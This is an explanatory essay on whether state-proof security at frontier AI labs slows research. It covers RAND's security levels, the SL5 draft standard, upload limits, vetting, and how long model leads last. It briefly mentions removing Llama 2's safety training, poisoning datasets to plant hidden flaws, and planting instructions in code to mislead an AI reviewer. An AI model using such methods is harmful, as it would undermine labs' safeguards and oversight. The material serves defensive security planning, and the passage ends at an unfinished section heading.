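# Competition, development speed and the cost of strict security at frontier AI labs

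## What is being protected, and why security might depend on rivals

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable in existence. Their most valuable property is information, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want it. Strict protection against these services would require isolated networks, closer vetting of staff and fewer people with access to the models, which may slow a lab's research. If its rivals do not take the same measures, the lab may fall behind, and spies who cannot get into it may try a rival instead. People who reason this way conclude that security against governments is a problem for the whole industry, and that no single lab will put itself at a disadvantage to solve it. Their argument has several steps, any of which could be wrong.

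### Weights and insights

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is why *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including national-security officials and senior staff of frontier AI companies. The weights are the product of everything a lab has spent on computing power, data and methods. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent per thousand word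 fragments.

Someone who steals a model can also remove its built-in refusals. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how his group at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building strong models. Some, such as a network design or a better way of cleaning data, concern the main training run. Others improve a model afterwards or make it cheaper to run. RAND left them out of its 2024 study but returned to them in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines what it would take to guard them.

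Weights and insights are very different targets. Weights run to terabytes and can sit on a small number of servers, so a lab can monitor and limit the data that leaves them. Most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the most important ones are often short. Participants in the 2026 study's workshop thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that a thief might need one kilobyte of a month's best secrets, compared with two terabytes for a set of weights. (That is a factor of two billion, although Dean writes of a million.) RAND had counted 38 ways to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted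 44 for insights, and most of the six additions involve watching or talking to people, such as talking to former employees or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also benefit a thief differently. The thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. An insight has to be built into a new model, which takes chips, data and engineers, but it improves every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made each later model more useful. A terrorist group would therefore have little use for a training recipe, while a state with its own AI companies might prefer it to the finished model.

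### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level, from SL1 to SL5, as the protection a lab would need against an attack of a given size.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | What such an operation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
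| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

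State attackers, meaning government intelligence services and the groups they back, become a main concern at SL4. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind every year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. The levels are cumulative, and RAND's benchmark is two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND described the top level more cautiously than the rest. It said that a system up to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it.

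The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore more clearly defined as a goal than as a list of controls.

The 2026 study keeps the same five attackers and adds a parallel set of levels for insights. A lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

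### Where the labs stand

Labs say little about their own security, so most public estimates come from outsiders, and they mostly concern weights. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In April 2025 Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 as of December 2024, assuming that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights directly, and thought Google might have reached level 3. Dean thought insights were less secure, because a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain them.

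In May 2025 Anthropic reported on stricter protections, called ASL-3, which include limits on outgoing data and a two-person rule for sensitive access. It said they were meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. In a talk the same month, *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for American labs, estimated that most labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated post, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2. It finds xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated non-state thief very implausible.

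The most recent estimate comes from *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay written after a reported breach at Anthropic in April of that year. It puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's practice of letting only approved programs run. A level guarantees little, since in the April breach a group of outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, names no RAND level. In it, the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and adds that it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

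These estimates are informed guesses that use different standards. Dean counts a level as reached only if the lab would stop the matching attacker with 95 percent probability, while RAND requires only that this be "likely". Together, the estimates suggest progress of less than one level in two years, and none of them puts a whole lab at SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the home page of Thiergart's group, says that on the present path AI will likely automate much of AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

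### Why labs compete on iteration speed

Iteration speed is how quickly a lab can get from an idea to an experimental result and on to the next idea. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, waits for chips, trains a small model, checks the results, asks a colleague about anything odd, and tries again. Most of these ideas fail, so the number of attempts matters a great deal.

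The successful ones add up fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite measurements on language models from 2012 to 2023 showing that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold drop each year. A small difference in pace therefore compounds. If two labs start level with the same chips, and strict security makes one of them a fifth slower at finding these gains, the slower lab will get about 20 percent less out of its chips than the other after one year and about 36 percent less after two. This assumes that the slower lab learns nothing from the faster one. That is surely too pessimistic, since some insights stay exclusive for only weeks, though others do for years.

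Labs have the usual commercial reasons for wanting to lead, and some also cite a public benefit. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that a company at the frontier can test safety and security practices under real conditions and reduce their cost, which makes other developers and lawmakers more likely to adopt them. A lab that fell behind would lose that influence. Anthropic also wrote that it does not think its position should be preserved no matter what, which implies that some delay is worth accepting, but it did not specify how much.

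### When one party's care depends on another's

In economics, an externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. For example, a tenant who props open the front door of an apartment building avoids having to use a key but raises every other tenant's risk of burglary. Weak security at a lab may also create an externality, if what a thief takes harms the public or helps a competitor of all the labs.

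In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if all acted, but anyone who acts alone ends up worse off. If a whole concert crowd is standing, everyone would be more comfortable and see just as well if they all sat down, but the first person to sit loses their view. A lab might be in the same position if it hardens, which here means raising its security well above its rivals'.

A security floor is a minimum level of security that every frontier lab must meet, by agreement or by law. The compulsory brake test for vans works the same way. A delivery firm spends money and takes vans off the road for days to maintain their brakes, but it does not lose customers to a firm that skips the work, because no firm may skip it.

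### The argument in three claims

Ladish gave an early version of the whole argument in the 2024 talk. He guessed that full protection against top state attackers would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and concluded that companies willing to pay for it would be at a disadvantage to the others, a "tragedy of the commons". The argument depends on three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

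Strict security slows research. If this is false, a lab can tighten security whenever it likes and risk only a larger bill. Ladish's third of the budget slows research only insofar as the money would otherwise have bought chips or researchers. The more direct worry is that security measures make the work itself harder. RAND wrote that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it, though its experts disagreed widely about how costly the strictest measures would be, and it thought that well-designed interfaces to the weights could remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be sharper for insights, because protecting what people know means restricting how they talk, travel and work. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret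 government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

All of these are judgments made in advance. Engineering specifications, such as the draft standard for SL5, can show which steps of an experiment a control would affect. It would be better still to time the same research work inside and outside a hardened environment. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they reduced productivity.

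Slower development may weaken a lab's competitive position, but a slower lab could still keep its customers, staff and investors, for instance because its lead is long or because buyers care about other things. One test is to look at labs that released a model late or held one back, and see what happened to their revenue and hiring and how long they took to catch up. Such cases are few, and labs seldom delay for security alone, so they will not settle how much a given delay harms a lab's position. Formal models of races can show when a small delay is ruinous and when it hardly matters, and those conditions can then be compared with the AI industry.

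Much of the benefit of one lab's security depends on what other labs do, which turns a private trade-off into a collective-action problem. This is the easiest of the three claims to overstate, because part of the benefit stays with the lab itself. The lab keeps its trade secrets and is harder to sabotage. Thiergart regards preventing sabotage as the main reason to protect American labs even if China has caught up with them. The public benefit of keeping a dangerous capability away from a hostile state does depend on other labs. It shrinks if another lab has a similar model with weaker security, but stays large if the secure lab is far ahead, since no other lab then has a comparable model to steal.

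The relevant evidence is therefore about substitutes: how many months separate the leading labs, how quickly one lab learns what another knows by rediscovering it or hiring the other's staff, and whether spies who fail at one company turn to the next. The last is the hardest to observe. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

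## What state-proof security would change in a lab's daily work

An engineering plan can show which security measures run in the background and which make a researcher stop and wait. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a lab would need to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that has worked since March 2025 with about 100 technical specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies. The contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

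The draft contains no timings and no comparison of the same research done inside and outside such an environment, so readers have to infer from the rules how much each measure would slow research. Version 0.1 also covers only the measures that a lab must plan years ahead. According to the draft, a lab is also expected to add most of the controls that high-security organisations already use. These would cause further delays.

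### Working on a closed network

The outermost layer of security is an air gap, which means the lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Attackers cannot break in over the internet or send stolen files out that way. But researchers lose web search, public code libraries and outside software services. The lab has to bring copies inside, or staff have to walk to another desk with an internet connection to look something up.

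The network may join several sites through encrypted links, including offices in San Francisco, so engineers would not have to live beside a remote data centre. Thiergart had warned in the 2025 talk that no engineers want to move to the desert. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The lab itself decides which models are capable enough to need this protection, and the others can stay on ordinary systems.

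Staff may find the rooms harder to get used to than the network. Every computer on the network must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded room modelled on those where American intelligence staff handle secret material. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls there, and windows wherever safety codes allow. People enter through a small lobby with interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest of five clearance grades may be inside without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

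Read literally, the escort rule could slow a lab more than anything else in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues intend the top vetting grade for the custodians of the weights, presumably a small group, yet everyone who uses the network has to sit in a Red Zone. A lab would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting, which would slow hiring, or have the custodians, its most trusted staff, spend working hours watching the rest. One custodian could perhaps watch a whole room, and a later version may relax the rule.

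The air gap also affects sales, because a lab could not serve customers from a network that is closed to the public. In 2025 Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a lab could keep running its models for users at all at SL5. RAND had exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and called for new hardware to protect them. The 2026 draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research. It argues that such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. If that is wrong, the air gap costs the lab revenue even when research continues at full speed.

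### Zones around the weights

The closed network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated zones for the systems that access a protected model's weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen there, as does mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. An attacker who has reached the wider network still has to cross another guarded boundary to get to the weights.

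Much research can be done outside the enclave that holds the lab's strongest model. A researcher can test a new way of cleaning data by training a small model in the wider network, where code is allowed to run without full human review. The strongest model can propose experiments and write their code inside the enclave, then have the code run outside on machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues chose this arrangement so that automated research could continue quickly.

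The enclaves would therefore burden some researchers more than others. Someone who works on small models might hardly notice them, while someone who studies the internals of the strongest model would work under their rules every day. Safety researchers often need the strongest model because they want to know how it in particular behaves. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give the user full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's rules even at SL3.

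### Code that has to wait

All code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave, and the AI chips check the signature themselves. This prevents a disloyal employee, or a spy using an employee's laptop, from running a program that copies the weights. The draft also bans interactive coding environments in enclaves, where a researcher could run one line of code and see the result before writing the next. Without them, fixing even a small mistake means testing and signing the program again.

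Signing individual operations is not enough, because an attacker might combine several individually harmless ones to leak data. To prevent this, the lab could allow only larger, fixed bundles of operations that it has already checked. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the engineering, and they do not know whether it would work for all the usual kinds of training and research.

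RAND's recommendations give researchers more freedom at SL3 than at SL5. At SL3, engineers can run any code on the weights if they work in an isolated room and carry no electronic storage in or out, or if they use a server that releases very little data. At SL5, the lab isolates the weights and also restricts the code. This makes sense against an attacker with a billion-dollar budget and inside help, but it removes much of the freedom that isolation might have allowed.

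A simple calculation shows how much the waiting could matter. Suppose that one experiment, from idea to result, takes 24 hours, and that approval adds four. Both numbers are illustrative, since the draft sets no time limit for review. The cycle now takes 28 hours, and the researcher completes 24/28 as many experiments as before, a loss of 14 percent. If only one experiment in five needs an enclave, the average wait is 0.8 hours and the loss is about 3 percent. In general, with a cycle of *T* hours, a wait of *w* hours and a share *p* of experiments that have to wait,

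share of cycles lost = *pw* / (*T* + *pw*).

If a lab at full speed becomes three times as efficient each year, and these gains slow in proportion to the cycles lost, the lab that loses 14 percent of its cycles would get about 15 percent less out of its chips after one year than an unhindered rival. The lab that loses 3 percent would get between 3 and 4 percent less. The share of the work that needs an enclave therefore matters as much as how long each approval takes.

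The loss is sensitive to both the approval time and the length of the research cycle. For SL4, RAND recommended that at least 24 hours pass between proposing and approving a change to the code through which people reach the weights, so that several colleagues can see the change and object. RAND meant the rule only for that code, which should change much less often than experiments do. If every experiment had to wait that long, the lab would lose half its cycles, and if one in five did, it would lose 17 percent. A fixed wait also takes away a larger share of cycles when research is faster. If AI models shortened the cycle to two hours while people still took four hours to approve code, a lab with one experiment in five in the enclave would lose 29 percent.

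The formula assumes that a researcher does nothing useful while waiting. In practice, researchers run several experiments at once, and a lab that does this well might complete almost as many as before, though each result would arrive later. Delays do more harm when the next idea depends on the last result, or when a large training run has stopped and thousands of chips sit idle until someone can change the code.

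### A narrow way out for data

A model's useful output is usually tiny compared with its weights. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out that a lab might therefore cap the data leaving its servers so tightly that even an intruder with full control of them could not get the weights out in a reasonable time. Thiergart and colleagues make such a cap the last line of defence around each enclave and want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

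A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying that file out over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 185 days. The slower connection can still carry about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) of text a second, assuming about four bytes per token.

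These inputs are also illustrative. The draft sets no maximum rate and lists it as an open question. In 2024, RAND suggested that at SL4, all connections out of a protected site should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND also advised labs to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could store each number less precisely or take only part of the model. The table applies this advice to the example.

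| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy all 2 terabytes | Time to copy a version one-tenth the size | Text it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 30 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days | 30,000 tokens a second |
| RAND's 5 percent a year (about 25 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years | 800 tokens a second |
| The same, with weights assumed ten times smaller | 200 years | 20 years | 80 tokens a second |

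The 1-megabit line is therefore less safe than it looks. In a year it could carry the whole model out almost twice, and it is about 40 times faster than RAND's figure allows. But the stricter limits would hinder work that this line could handle easily. If each AI research agent produced 50 tokens a second (also an assumed figure), the 1-megabit line could serve 600 agents. A line held to the 5 percent limit could serve 16, and one held to the strictest limit only one or two.

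Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within a tight limit on outgoing data. The lab can delete a model's written reasoning and send out only the answer, summarise results before they leave, or move any system that needs a lot of data into the enclave. The strongest model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* adds that ordinary text compresses better than weights do, so a lab that compresses its output can set a lower limit and still send out as much text. The limit also gives the lab time to notice an intruder.

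RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought a lab could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. The table suggests one reason both views could seem reasonable, which is that the harm depends almost entirely on the rate and on how much text the work needs. Looser versions, such as Anthropic's, are clearly practical, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Upload limits do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can fit into a short message.

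### Moving a model by courier

Each enclave has to stay in one facility, and no network cable may connect two enclaves directly. To move more data than the outgoing limit allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives. These rules keep the weights off long-distance lines that a state might tap and prevent an intruder in one enclave from moving straight into another.

An occasional copy of a finished model would be delayed by perhaps a day. Training across several data centres is much harder, because the machines in a training run normally exchange updates far more often than a daily courier could deliver them. The volume of data is manageable, since a courier who delivers 2 terabytes a day moves as much as a line running constantly at 185 megabits a second. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative solution, in which each site trains separately by reinforcement learning (trial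 and error with rewards) and the sites combine their updates daily. They concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under the rule.

A lab that can fit its largest training run into one data centre would lose little under the rule. A lab that has spread its chips over several states might have to redesign its training or leave some chips out, which could delay it far more than a few hours' wait for code approval. The paper calls for evidence on whether strong encryption could make long-distance links safe enough, which might allow the rule to be relaxed.

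### Trusting people

Under dual authorisation, two people must approve a sensitive action, such as an operation on the weights or on the keys that protect them. If the action involves the weights, one of the two must be a weight custodian. A single bribed employee, or a spy with one stolen password, can then do much less. If the lab requires a second person only for rare actions and always has a custodian on duty, the rule should cause only occasional delays of a few minutes. Applying it to every experiment would slow research much more.

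Vetting slows hiring and transfers between teams. Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five grades, depending on how close the person comes to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long background form based on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two grades, the lab also interviews the candidate and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. The middle grade brings limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, the next requires notice of travel, and the highest continues some restrictions after the person leaves.

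These checks are meant to find people whom a foreign intelligence service has planted or recruited, or could blackmail. Lower grades of screening reduce the burden on staff who never come near the weights, and new staff can receive provisional access under extra controls while their checks continue. A private system may also be faster than official clearances, which Thiergart considered too slow for AI companies and which would not suit their many foreign researchers well. The proposal does not yet settle how to screen people who are not American citizens, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow.

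A private company can learn only so much about a candidate, and the draft leaves open whether any private vetting is good enough for SL5 or whether the government has to help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists assistance with vetting among the ways defence and intelligence agencies should work with willing AI companies. It also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. Such a ban would disrupt many labs far more than background checks would, because they could not quickly replace the people they lost.

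### Checking what comes in

An air gap does not stop an attack that arrives inside a file. Someone could plant text in a public dataset that gives a model a hidden flaw, or put instructions in code to mislead an AI reviewer. Under the draft, all outside data therefore goes to a separate holding area first. Software checks it, people examine at least a sample of what the software flags, and only accepted material moves on. The rule covers anything a model might read, including training data, prompts, images and configuration files.

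This slows down a researcher who wants to try a new dataset or software library, and the delay depends on the number of false alarms. For example, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 documents would produce 100,000 false alarms in a training set of one billion. One reviewer spending a minute on each would need more than 40 working weeks. Thiergart and colleagues allow labs to review a sample instead, and to apply stricter checks only to riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code.

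This looks like one of the weaker trade-offs in the draft. The delay is certain, but the draft itself says that the best available detectors cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. It asks labs to fund further research and to record which version of a detector checked each file, so that they can rescan old data when better detectors appear.

Attackers could also get in through a lab's suppliers, for example through a hidden flaw built into a chip at the factory or malicious code in a popular software package. The draft concentrates on hardware. Labs would buy from approved suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. They would also use several suppliers, though the draft acknowledges that the market does not always offer a choice. Most of this would slow purchasing and the arrival of new equipment, and researchers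 would notice it only occasionally.

Strict software rules would affect them more. RAND wrote that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review at SL4 because they depend on so many other packages. At SL5, it called for software only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. A lab that rewrites its tools takes engineers away from other work, and the new tools may contain mistakes that years of public use would have exposed. Most of this burden ends once the lab has good replacements.

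### What a lab could prepare in advance

Security measures that researchers seldom encounter do little to slow development. They include shielded equipment racks, guards, protected storage for encryption keys, checks when a chip starts up, and second approvals for rare actions. Some of these are expensive, and encrypting all traffic between chips might also reduce computing performance, though the draft does not estimate by how much. Measures that affect every experiment slow development more. These are the approval of enclave code, the ban on interactive tools, the loss of internet access and the rules of the Red Zone. A limit on outgoing data can belong to either group, depending on how strict it is.

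How long a security measure takes to introduce is separate from how much it disrupts daily work. A manager could ban interactive coding tomorrow, and it would disrupt researchers' work immediately. Secure chips would barely affect anyone's work but take years to obtain, because the manufacturer has to include the protections before it finishes the design. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some protections, and that commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attack. Secure buildings and a vetting department also take a long time to set up.

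This difference lets a lab prepare for SL5 before adopting it. The Task Force wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. (The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, gives the aim as three to six months.) A lab would order the chips and construct the buildings now, while its researchers kept working as they do today. It would introduce the disruptive rules only when its models became dangerous or valuable enough to justify them.

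*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes the same approach for the whole United States. Nevo, the first-named author on RAND's 2024 study, wrote it for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Over two to three years, government agencies would help develop secure hardware and software, improve staff screening, and test the defences of important AI systems with simulated attacks every quarter. They would first build small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not do the main training. A pilot could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale, government-owned secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

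Nevo argues that externalities and competition keep labs from doing enough on security by themselves. The proposal does not estimate how far a lab that acted alone would fall behind, but it would reduce that disadvantage, since public money would pay for much of the preparation and every lab could use the results. Nevo also maintains that having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for government-funded research and construction, but less clearly true inside a lab, where security staff need time from the same engineers who keep the training runs going.

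A more serious problem with the six-month plan is that a lab would probably switch to SL5 when its models were about to speed up research dramatically, which is also when it would lose the most ground to competitors by slowing down. Its managers would then have a strong reason to wait a little longer. Until the six-month change was complete, a spy could still steal the weights under the old protections, and the lab could not undo the theft afterwards.

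Staff would also have to learn new habits under pressure. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a blog post for chief information security officers, recommends letting engineers try a rough version of a new system first. They complain about the friction and return to their usual tools while the security team improves the system. If the team waits until security is urgent, everyone has to use whatever it can put together quickly. The post suggests that a lab could prepare for an air gap by experimenting with a new office for employees who like to work from home.

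MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the SL5 team is building mock secure data centres with frontier labs and is aiming for 2028. If the labs run real research in them, they could measure how long approvals take and how many experiments need an enclave. The estimates above depend most on these two numbers.

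## What labs, insiders and the market show about delay

No public study compares a frontier lab's research speed before and after it tightened security. The evidence that security slows research comes instead from people who have worked in the labs, restrictions the labs have disclosed, and other fields where strict rules took effect suddenly. The evidence on how delay affects a lab's position is firmer, because outsiders can see when a model is released, how well it scores and sometimes how much its maker earns.

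### What former employees say

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that former employees of frontier labs have described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow progress towards stronger models. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders doubted that the company would be ready in time, and thought the whole industry had the same incentive to put rapid development first.

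Such accounts are good evidence of motive. People inside the labs believe security takes time, and some of them think managers neglect it for that reason. But they may be wrong about how much time it takes. Closing the gaps Saunders described might have taken a small team a few weeks, with little effect on experiments afterwards. Former employees who speak out publicly are also more likely than their old colleagues to be unhappy with how the lab worked.

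### What is hard to introduce

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity field between January and March 2025. They asked the industry and security experts, among other things, which measures in RAND's security levels were hardest to introduce and whether security conflicted with a model's performance or accessibility. Relatively few of the 17 were current lab employees. Mitch and colleagues used the answers in developing recommendations on how government could help, so the answers are a better guide to where labs need help than to where they would lose time.

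Part of the difficulty is that labs lack detailed instructions. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five sets of security guidance and found several that had no detailed standard. These included limits on outgoing data, monitoring of how people and programs use the weights, and confidential computing, which isolates data while a chip is working on it. In 2025 no company had used confidential computing at the scale of frontier training. A lab that wants these protections has to work out much of the design itself. Another measure on the list, a policy of putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals, could affect research every day.

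Mitch and colleagues, like Thiergart, warn that official security clearances could delay labs' work. The agency that handles clearances already has a backlog, and requiring them for sensitive jobs could shrink the pool of researchers. They also expect some labs to resist simulated attacks by government teams, partly for fear of disruption. One such exercise at a federal agency lasted eight months. Interviewees also said that government warnings were sometimes of no practical use and that the number of agencies involved was confusing, though these problems had little to do with research speed.

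### Restrictions inside the labs

The most useful public description of tighter rules at a lab is a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had moved much of its technology onto offline systems, blocked unapproved internet connections, and limited knowledge of sensitive projects to chosen employees. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that the rules were very tight at first, giving people access to everything or nothing. OpenAI later became more precise about who needed to know what.

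This is an anecdote, but it suggests that some of the delay is temporary. A crude rule keeps out people the project needs, and managers then learn where to make exceptions. Despite the secrecy, OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, before its rivals had comparable reasoning models, though it might have released it sooner without the rules.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its controls than about how they affect its staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes Anthropic's cap on outgoing data as progress towards SL4, although Anthropic enforces the cap in its network and RAND's SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay urges labs to survey their staff about how stricter controls would change their work. A lab that repeated the survey after each new restriction would learn which restrictions staff found most disruptive, even if it never published the answers.

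### What happened in other fields

Research on dangerous germs allows a comparison of costs before and after security was tightened. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American laws required laboratories that handled certain germs to register, account for their stocks and submit staff to government background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, a 2010 paper by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, compared the number of publications on anthrax and Ebola with research funding. The cost of each paper rose roughly two- to fivefold.

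The total number of papers rose as well, because the government was spending far more on the subject, but each dollar produced fewer papers. A rich AI lab might also keep up its output by hiring more people and buying more chips, though a rival with the same money and looser rules would still be faster. The figure probably overstates the effect of the rules, since a sudden increase in funding often pays for buildings and equipment first and produces papers later.

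The closest evidence for software comes from a survey by Google's DORA research group. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* found that organisations that needed an outside body's formal approval for software changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no sign that this kind of approval made changes less likely to fail. The link need not be causal, because organisations with fragile systems may demand more approvals. Still, it is a reason for a lab to have close colleagues and automated tests approve enclave code, and to avoid committee approval where it can.

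The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos shows another way to limit the delay that security causes. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that General Leslie Groves wanted each scientist to know only what the job required, while Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists inside the fence. Oppenheimer largely got his way, and the laboratory held regular meetings where researchers could discuss one another's problems. An AI lab could likewise guard its outer boundary strictly and let vetted researchers talk freely within it. This would let researchers keep iterating quickly but leave the lab more exposed to a spy who had passed the vetting.

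### How long a lead lasts

If strict security does slow a lab down, how quickly would the lab lose its place? Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the date of the report by Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*. The model scored 174, five points more than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the lead was worth

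5 / 14 × 12 months ≈ 4.3 months of progress.

By 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the leading model. That model's lead, equal to four months of average progress, had lasted about a week.

Both numbers are correct. The index measures how much better one public model is than another, while how soon a rival catches up depends on what it already has in development. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so the gap between the labs was much smaller than the public scores implied on 9 November. A lab that thinks it has four months to spare for security may have almost none.

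The same scale can be used to estimate how far a slowdown would put a lab behind a rival. If a lab's score would otherwise rise by 14 points a year and security slows its progress by a fraction *s*, it falls 14*s* points behind an equal rival each year. In the earlier illustration, where every experiment waited four hours for approval, the lab lost 14 percent of its research cycles. It would be about 2 points behind after a year, which is less than two months of progress at the old pace. If only one experiment in five had to wait, the gap would be about 0.4 points. A lab that lost half its cycles would fall 7 points behind in a year, and would lose a five-point lead in under nine months.

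These figures are probably too high, because some of the yearly gain comes from larger training runs, which many security rules would barely affect. They suggest that a large slowdown would soon be obvious in the rankings, but a small one would be hard to see for the first year or so, because release timing can move the lead by five points in a week.

### Three interruptions in 2026

Three events in 2026 show what happened when a leading lab could not sell its best model or chose not to.

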